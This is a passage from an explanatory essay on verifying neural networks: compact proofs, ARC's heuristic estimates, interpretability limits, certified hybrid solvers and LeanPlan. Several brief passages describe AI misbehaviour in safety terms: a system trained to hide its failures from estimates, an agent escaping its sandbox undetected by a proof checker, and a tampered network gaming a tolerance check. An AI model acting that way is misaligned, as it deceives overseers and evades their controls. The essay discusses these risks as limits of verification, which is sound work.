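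The researchers studied the internals of one network, then used measurements to check that the others work the same way. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. The layer then copies what it attends to, so each number mostly raises its own score. If the input is 10, 12, 3, 11, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6% and the 3 gets almost none, so the network answers 12. The order of the numbers and the "direct path", which carries the last number around the attention layer, have little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can only cause a mistake when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

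### Shorter proofs prove less

Each proof shows that the network is right on at least a certain fraction of all inputs. A computer calculates this lower bound from the weights, and a short written argument, the same for every network of this design, shows that the bound never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

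The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64.

A much shorter proof uses the structure of the attention layer. Take the input 5, 9, 7, 3 and one wrong answer. If we ignore the small effect of order, each of the four numbers contributes one term to a sum, and the network prefers 9 to the wrong answer if the sum is positive. Write s(5) for the term from the 5, and so on. Now compare two simpler inputs:

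- 5, 9, 5, 3 has the sum 2s(5) + s(9) + s(3).
- 7, 9, 7, 3 has the sum 2s(7) + s(9) + s(3).

The average of these sums is s(5) + s(9) + s(7) + s(3), which is the sum for the original input. If the network is right on both simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs made from a largest number, a last number and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these three.

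Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so these proofs group them together and assume the worst case among them. The researchers built 100 variants of this idea, which brings the total to 102 strategies with the two longer proofs. The table gives average results over the 151 networks for five of these strategies.

| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
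|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with cheaper bounds on attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

"Regrouping" keeps two worst cases consistent with each other. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another contributes −10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10, because it lets the largest number be even for the first part and odd for the second. Adding the two parts before looking for the worst case avoids this. Regrouping takes little work only if the second part depends on little else, and the researchers knew which parts of their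 networks meet this condition because they had studied them. It doubled the accuracy they could prove with almost no extra work.

The three-number proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the operations by a further factor of sixteen lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Testing a few thousand random inputs would give a tighter bound on accuracy than any of the short proofs, but only with high probability.

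### Proofs as a test of explanations

If an explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid but the proved accuracy is low, because the calculation uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Some of the 100 variants replace the network's full table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. At the same proof length, networks that fit this pattern more closely had higher proved accuracy. In the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in proved accuracy between networks.

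Interpretability needs tests like this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple.

Other researchers have extended the method to slightly harder tasks. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used it to check an explanation of networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Yip and colleagues studied modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their networks include a layer of ReLUs, which the largest-number networks lack. The team analysed this layer by treating the sum over its units as an approximation of an integral with a known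 formula.

In all these tasks a simple rule gives the right answer, so the proof only has to compare the network with the rule. A delivery network has no such rule, so even with a perfect account of how it builds routes, we would still have to prove the lower bound.

### Why small unexplained errors ruin a bound

No explanation so far covers everything in a trained network. The unexplained part looks like random noise. It usually does little harm, but this can be very hard to prove.

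Suppose the part of a network that people understand puts the right answer 0.5 ahead of its nearest rival. There are also 64 unexplained terms, each of which shifts the lead up or down by 0.01. If the directions are unrelated, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about √64 × 0.01 = 0.08, so the right answer stays well ahead. But a proof has to allow for all 64 terms reducing the lead, by a total of 0.64. That is more than 0.5, so the proof fails.

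The difference between the worst case and the typical case grows when errors pass through several components. Multiplying 64 numbers of size 1 by a 64 × 64 table of unexplained weights, each of size 0.01, typically gives results of about 0.08. The worst case is 0.64, which is 8 times as large. After a second table of the same kind, the worst case is 64 times the typical size, and after a third it is 512 times.

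Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices together. In the full product, the strongest pattern is about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that pattern loses very little. They then tried to save more work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proved accuracy fell to almost nothing. Multiplying the matrices in full shows that the errors don't build up, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that work. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

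If they are right, better interpretability will not remove the problem. The problem would also affect any proof about the Sokoban network based on its path channels, because the proof would have to account for the worst-case effect of the other channels.

### The presumption of independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds on the noise with estimates of its typical effect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has been developing a theory of such estimates. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

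The theory starts from the *presumption of independence*, under which two quantities are treated as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think they are connected. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set this out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). An interview with Xu on the podcast AXRP (2023) presents the paper as an attempt to make heuristic mathematical reasoning precise. A *heuristic argument* chains together such assumptions to reach an estimate. It isn't a proof, and a new argument can overturn it.

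In the example with 64 unexplained terms, if their directions are independent, the chance that they wipe out the lead of 0.5 is about 4 in 100 billion. But suppose 40 of the terms depend on the same feature of the input and always push the same way as each other. When they push against the lead, they reduce it by 0.4, and the other 24 terms only have to remove the remaining 0.1. The overall estimate rises to about 1.6%. The original arithmetic was correct, but the assumption of independence made the estimate too low by a factor of hundreds of millions.

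Such estimates are most clearly useful for very rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

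A proof that uses only the three separate probabilities can show that catastrophes happen at most once in a million runs, because the three conditions can't all hold more often than any one of them does. It can't prove a smaller limit, because one unusual kind of input might trigger all three. In that case the true probability could be 10⁻⁶, and the heuristic estimate would be a trillion times too low. This kind of connection is a particular concern when someone has designed or trained a system to hide its failures.

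### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete target, the *matching sampling principle*. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives a typical error of ε times the output's standard deviation. With 10,000 inputs, for example, ε is 0.01. The principle is a conjecture that for every type of network, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well in about the same time, provided that it also receives a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be as long as the network itself and incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to use it. (The full statement asks for this accuracy on average over many questions about the network, since otherwise the "explanation" could simply state the answer.)

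ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, and the network then returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs out of 2³⁰. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001, because it counts the 100 tested outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network in fact always returns 1, this estimate is terrible, and it stays that way until someone explains why the network always returns 1.

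ARC's method for ordinary layered networks works forwards from the distribution of the inputs. It calculates the average of each unit in the first layer, how much each unit varies and how the units vary together, then uses these to calculate the same figures for the next layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives its average output, about 0.40, without any test inputs. Tracking more relationships between units takes longer but usually makes the result more accurate.

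For networks with random weights, this approach now beats sampling. In the 2026 overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher counts the algorithm among the agenda's most prized results. ARC has also matched sampling on several mathematical problems involving randomness, such as estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logic formula, and has since developed fairly general methods for problems of this type. In earlier work on rare outputs, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals also beat naive sampling.

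ARC has made much less progress on trained networks than on random ones, which have learned nothing. In 2025 it had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights is trained. According to the 2026 overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding learned structure and passing it to an estimator, and continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".

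Even finding the explanation may require more than the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. A network could in principle be scrambled the same way. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. This would not help someone who receives a finished network from a supplier.

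For a learned optimiser, success would mean a good estimate of how often it misses the optimum, or by how much on average. When failures are rare, such an estimate could be far more informative than testing, but it would not prove whether the optimiser finds the optimum on any particular problem. Sampling has a proved margin of error for any network, while ARC's guarantees so far are averages over random networks.

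### How much of a large network can anyone explain?

Compact proofs need an explanation of nearly the whole network, and the largest interpretability teams have stopped making that their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted its main focus from a long-term effort to understand a model's mechanisms fully to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is a concern that models increasingly think without putting their reasoning into words, which makes problems harder to catch from the outside. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

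Newer tools for interpreting networks are of little use in proofs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful, and a description that is usually accurate gives no bound on what the network does when the description is wrong.

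Some researchers are much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues against the common view that networks mix unrelated concepts within each neuron. From preliminary checks of a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a compatible finding from a companion study, in which a neuron rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

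If Cammarata is right, large networks do have natural parts, and people could try to prove something about each part separately. That would be progress, because the lack of such parts is one reason learned optimisers are harder to prove things about than A*. But a proof needs an exact condition, such as that a neuron's output never exceeds 0.1 unless the text mentions a ship, whereas "one main job" is a judgement about what the neuron usually does. Cammarata's percentages also depend on how he counts weak activity, which a proof has to account for because it could add up.

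An explanation of a large model has to account for many neurons. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. Keeping the most active 8% or so of the tested neurons at each token and switching off the rest raised the model's average loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

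Those 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the largest model's total, which leaves about a million outside the explanation at each token. If each of these could shift a score by 0.001 and the shifts were independent, their combined effect would typically be about 1, but in the worst case it would be about 1,000. A compact proof has to allow for the worst case, so it could fail on this model even if people understood every neuron that matters. A heuristic argument might still give a sensible estimate.

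Small networks trained for a single task are better candidates for compact proofs, and their designers may be able to make them easier to explain. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none, without changing its size or training data. Certified training already makes networks easier to verify, though somewhat less accurate, and a design that leaves less activity unexplained might make compact proofs easier too.

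## Can the answers be certified instead of the network?

Nobody can yet explain enough of a large network to prove that its answers are optimal, but someone who only needs to trust the answers can check each one instead. Certifying algorithms return each answer with a certificate, which is extra data that a simple program uses to check the answer. The check does not depend on how the answer was found, so a trained network can replace the algorithm if something supplies the certificate.

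### Two networks and a solver

Klamkin and colleagues applied this idea to economic dispatch, the problem of meeting electricity demand at the lowest cost. It is a linear programme, so any valid dual values give a lower bound on the cost. For each new problem, their hybrid solver takes these steps:

1. One network predicts the output of each power station, and a repair step turns the prediction into a feasible plan.
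2. A second network predicts dual values, and a formula completes them so that they give a valid lower bound.
3. The program subtracts the lower bound from the plan's cost. If this duality gap is at most ε, it returns the plan.
4. Otherwise, a classical solver computes an optimal plan, and the program returns that.

The worst-case gap is at most ε. If the program returns a plan in step 3, the optimum is no lower than the bound, so the plan's cost exceeds the optimum by at most ε. If it reaches step 4, the gap is zero. The proof doesn't depend on the networks' weights, so the guarantee would hold even if the weights were random, although the solver would then have to do almost all the computation. The safeguarded update rules described earlier also tolerate bad networks, but they guarantee only that the method converges eventually.

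The two-station grid from the section on worst-case gaps shows how the repairs work. One station charges 20 euros per megawatt-hour, the other charges 50, and each can produce up to 100 MW. If demand is 110 MW, the cheapest plan takes 100 MW from the first station and 10 MW from the second, and costs 2,500 euros an hour. Suppose the first network predicts 99 MW and 1 MW, which is 10 MW short of demand. The stations have 1 MW and 99 MW of unused capacity, 100 MW in total, so the repair step covers the shortfall by raising each station's output by a tenth of its unused capacity. The repaired plan, 99.1 MW and 10.9 MW, costs 2,527 euros an hour.

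The second network predicts a price per megawatt-hour, say 48 euros. For any feasible outputs a and b, which must add up to 110,

20a + 50b = 48·110 − 28a + 2b ≥ 5,280 − 2,800 + 0 = 2,480,

because a is at most 100 and b is at least 0. The certified gap is therefore 47 euros, or 1.9% of the lower bound. The true gap is 27 euros, or 1.1% of the optimum. With a tolerance of 2% the program returns this plan, and with a tolerance of 1% it calls the solver.

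The same calculation gives a valid lower bound for any price, but the bound is weak if the price is poorly chosen. At 40 euros the bound is only 2,400, so even the optimal plan would have a certified gap of 4.2%, and the solver would run unnecessarily.

In the larger grids, the second network also predicts one number for each power line. As in the proxies of Chen and colleagues, a plan may overload a line at a penalty, which here is 150,000 per unit of overload. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a correct fallback solver. Rounding errors could let through a plan whose true gap is very slightly above ε.

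### A day of simulated dispatch

Klamkin and colleagues trained the two networks together to make the average duality gap small, which required no solved examples. Training ran for 5,000 rounds, each using 20,480 newly generated problems, for a total of about 100 million.

They also tried a loss that counts only the part of each gap above 1%, because a gap below that tolerance never triggers the solver and reducing it further saves no time. The table shows how networks trained this way performed on 240,000 new problems per grid, the number needed to simulate one day, hour by hour, in 10,000 scenarios.

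| Buses | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speedup at 0.5% tolerance | Speedup at 1% | Speedup at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

On the 9,241-bus grid, a 925-fold speedup brings the total time down to about 0.77 seconds, most of it spent running the networks. The comparison gives the networks one graphics processor and the solver 24 ordinary processors that share the work perfectly. It leaves out the 70 minutes of training, in which the solver could have finished about six such batches. The method therefore saves time for people who solve similar problems repeatedly.

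The speedup in the first row is only 1.9 because the networks were trained for one tolerance and used at another. When trained on the whole gap, the same networks reached a speedup of 168 at 0.5%, but only 589 at 1%.

An older way to combine a network with a solver is to start the solver from the network's prediction and run it to completion. The answer then has the solver's full guarantee, but the speedup is limited because the solver still has to run on every problem. Klamkin and colleagues cite speedups of 2 to 25 times.

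Offline verification is far more limited in scale, and it left the worst-case gap on a 1,354-bus grid almost unknown. The hybrid solver does not require that figure because it checks only the problems it is given.

### A heuristic with its own proof

A network can also write a program and a proof that the program is correct. LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues' system from the section on classical algorithms, does this for A*. A language model writes the heuristic, and Lean's kernel checks the proof that the heuristic is admissible. One proof covers a whole family of planning tasks, such as all those in which a lift delivers passengers, while the hybrid solver needs a new certificate for every answer.

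LeanPlan first translates the rules of the family into Lean. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then acts as an agent: it writes a heuristic and a proof, runs both, and revises them when the proof fails or the search is slow. A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible, so a proof alone is too easy a test. LeanPlan therefore accepts a heuristic only if A* with that heuristic solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expands fewer states on the tasks that both solve.

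Even when the agent reports success, a separate program rebuilds everything and rejects the result if the agent has added an axiom or used `sorry`, a Lean command that stands in for a missing proof. Pereira and colleagues also proved that any plan their implementation of A* returns is optimal if the heuristic is admissible. These theorems apply to the code that the planner runs, so there is no exported copy that could differ from the verified version.

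### Counting a lift's remaining actions

In the lift tasks, every action costs 1. The lift can move directly from one floor to any other, a passenger can board, and a passenger can leave at their destination. The generated heuristic uses three sets:

- W contains the passengers who are still waiting.
- R contains the passengers who are riding in the lift.
- F contains every floor where a waiting passenger has to be picked up or where a waiting or riding passenger has to get out, except the floor where the lift is now.

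Each waiting passenger still has to board and leave, which takes two actions. Each riding passenger only has to leave. The lift must also visit every floor in F, and each move reaches only one floor. These actions are all different, so the remaining cost is at least

h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|.

The formal proof shows that h is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than 1. When a passenger boards, W loses one member and R gains one, so 2|W| + |R| falls by 1. When a passenger leaves, R loses one member. Neither action changes F, because both happen on the current floor, which F excludes. A move removes at most one floor from F, the one the lift reaches. At the goal, all three sets are empty.

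Suppose the lift is on floor 1, Ana wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and Ben wants to go from 3 to 2. The heuristic starts at 6, but the shortest plan takes 7 actions:

| Action | W | R | F | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Ana, Ben | none | 2, 3 | 6 |
| Move to 2 | Ana, Ben | none | 3 | 5 |
| Ana boards | Ben | Ana | 3 | 4 |
| Move to 3 | Ben | Ana | 2 | 4 |
| Ana leaves | Ben | none | 2 | 3 |
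| Ben boards | none | Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Move to 2 | none | Ben | none | 1 |
| Ben leaves | none | none | none | 0 |

The move to floor 3 leaves h unchanged because the lift has to return to floor 2 for Ben. The heuristic counts that floor only once, so it underestimates the cost, which an admissible heuristic may do.

The language model also wrote a heuristic for a version of Sokoban in which each box has its own target. For each box that is off its target, one part of the heuristic counts the fewest pushes needed to get it there if no other box were in the way. Each push moves only one box, so the sum of these counts is a lower bound on the pushes still needed. Researchers found nothing that could serve as such a bound inside the Sokoban network, but the language model wrote one as readable code, even though its own weights are just as opaque.

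### How well LeanPlan works

LeanPlan obtained a proved heuristic for all 13 families of tasks that Pereira and colleagues tried. Each heuristic took an average of about 70 minutes and $17 of computing. Ten families came from a 2023 planning competition. The researchers wrote the other three themselves, so those three could not have been in the model's public training data. Each planner had five minutes per task.

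LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition tasks and 67 of the 270 new ones, while Scorpion solved 221 and 51. Much of the difference on the competition tasks comes from one family, in which a worker has to collect enough spanners on the way to a gate to tighten all the nuts there. The generated heuristic detects when too few spanners remain, and LeanPlan solved 72 of those tasks against Scorpion's 30. Without that family, LeanPlan leads by only 209 to 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the other nine families. The heuristics did generalise to larger problems, however. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their family, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

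The proof assumes certain facts about each task, for example that no block starts with two others directly on top of it. The agent chooses these conditions, and LeanPlan checks them before every search and rejects any task that fails. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also exposed a mistake in one of the competition's training tasks, which listed a tile as free although a robot was standing on it.

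LeanPlan also cannot prove that a task has no solution. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so it uses 2⁴⁰ in place of infinity and discards every state with an estimate that high. A discarded state could still have an extremely long plan, so when the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan. Users must trust Lean's kernel and compiler, the program that reads the tasks, and the Lean definitions of the planning language. LeanPlan supports only tasks in which every action costs the same.

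LeanPlan guarantees that any plan it finds is optimal, but it left more than two thirds of the competition tasks unsolved. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained networks that choose each action without any search. Given up to an hour per task, these networks solved about 62% of the same 900 tasks, including every lift task. But their lift plans averaged 490 steps, while LAMA, a conventional planner that does not guarantee optimal plans, also solved every lift task and averaged 301 steps. The networks' lift plans were therefore at least 189 steps longer than optimal on average. Someone who needs any workable plan for a huge task may still reasonably prefer the networks.

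### AI-written proofs

Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software, including LEDA's matching program. LeanPlan's heuristics are easier to verify than that program, but AI systems now also write much longer proofs.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, based on a published proof. A researcher gave them occasional high-level instructions.

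Two months later, 1,000 agents did it again in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, and their proof was one-seventh as long (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). But the earlier project supplied them with 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 lemmas already proved.

People can rely on a proof without understanding how Claude found it, because Lean rejects any faulty step unless Lean itself has a bug. But Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the intended one. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. A company that wants a proof about its own scheduling software has no existing statement to compare with, so it must write the statement carefully itself.

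An opaque system can thus help produce a transparent algorithm with a guarantee. One AI-assisted example is an algorithm for finding shortest paths, the problem that A* solves. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) describes the algorithm, which works on graphs whose connections run in both directions. For a graph with n points and m connections, it computes the distances from one point to all others in expected time proportional to m + n log log log n. The triple logarithm is only about 2.3 for a billion points. The algorithm's random choices affect only its running time, and every run that finishes returns exact distances.

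Transparency also makes a guarantee provable for the same paper's minimum cut algorithm, but the guarantee is weaker. A minimum cut is a set of connections with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. The algorithm always returns a real cut and its exact weight, but a single run is only guaranteed to find a minimum cut with probability at least two thirds. Keeping the best of 20 independent runs reduces the chance of missing it to at most about 3 in 10 billion.

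### Problems without short certificates

Anyone can quickly confirm that a delivery route visits every customer and takes 17 minutes, but confirming that no route is quicker is much harder. Unless NP equals coNP, which few computer scientists believe, some large delivery problems have no short certificate of optimality, however the route was found.

Certificates from linear programming can be too weak to prove that an answer is optimal. Suppose a town has four junctions, with a street between every two of them, and wants a camera on at least one end of every street. It needs three cameras, because any two junctions without one would leave the street between them unwatched. If half-cameras were allowed, half a camera at each junction would be enough, for a total of two. Lower bounds from dual values also apply to half-cameras, so they can never prove that the town needs more than two cameras.

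A network that always gave the correct answer, three cameras, would still leave a duality gap of one camera, so a hybrid solver with any smaller tolerance would always reject its answer. Li and colleagues note that solvers sometimes find a near-optimal solution early and then spend most of the remaining time raising the lower bound, as happened with the tour of Korean bars. LeanPlan doesn't need a short certificate because its users trust a search that has been proved correct, but that search may take exponentially long.

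The argument about NP and coNP applies to written proofs. In an *interactive proof*, the checker asks random questions, and a prover who is lying will almost certainly give a wrong answer. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, you would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

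*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts Adi Shamir's proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This class includes checking that no shorter route exists. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help a network that has found a good route but can't determine whether it is the best.

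Researchers have begun to train networks for this role. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues, which must prove each answer correct to a fixed, hand-written checker. The checker has to guard against false proofs from every possible prover, while the model's success rate is an average over some distribution of questions. As with the hybrid solver, poor training would make the system less useful without weakening the guarantee.

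### Tasks without an agreed objective

A certificate of optimality needs a precisely defined objective and set of permitted answers. Nobody has these for "write a fair reference letter" or "propose a good housing policy". A checker could confirm that a housing policy stays within its budget, but no bound can show that the policy is close to the best one. People could agree on a score and certify answers against it, but by Goodhart's law, optimising the score would tend to make it a worse measure of what they wanted.

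Much useful work can be only partly certified. A proof can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but usually not that its menus are easy to use. Even LeanPlan's plans are optimal only for the written model of the task, and Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can lead to plans that are unsafe or suboptimal in the real world.

### What a certificate leaves unchecked

Lean would have rejected any false proof of Fermat's theorem, but Anthropic still restricted the 1,000 agents. According to Martin, each worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Lean checks only the proof, so it would not detect an agent that submitted a valid proof and also tried to break out of its sandbox.

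A certificate also doesn't determine which of the acceptable answers a network returns. In the two-station grid, a 1% tolerance allows an extra 25 euros an hour at a demand of 110 MW, and moving 0.8 MW from the cheap station to the expensive one costs 24 euros. A network that always did this would pass every check if the lower bound were exact, and it would raise the expensive station's sales by 8%. Someone who tampered with the training could exploit this. A smaller tolerance limits the damage but sends more problems to the solver.

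### When the fallback is slow

The hybrid solver guarantees the quality of its answers but not its speed. The next table shows the estimated speedup on the 9,241-bus grid for different shares of problems that reach the solver, assuming those problems take as long to solve as the average problem.

| Share sent to the solver | Total time for 240,000 problems | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7 s | 1,000 |
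| 1% | 7.8 s | 92 |
| 10% | 72 s | 10 |
| 100% | 712 s | none |

The share of problems left to the solver could rise suddenly. If a heatwave or a failed power line produces problems unlike those in training, both networks may do badly on most of them. The solver would then have to handle the whole batch just when the operator needs answers quickly, and an operator who had bought computers for the average workload would not have enough.

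This is manageable for economic dispatch, where the classical solver averages less than a tenth of a second of processor time per problem, but an exact fallback for delivery routing could run for months. A firm whose vans leave at eight o'clock would have to use the best route found by then, along with the best lower bound available. The certificate would no longer guarantee a gap below ε, but it would still give an upper limit on the time the firm could be losing.
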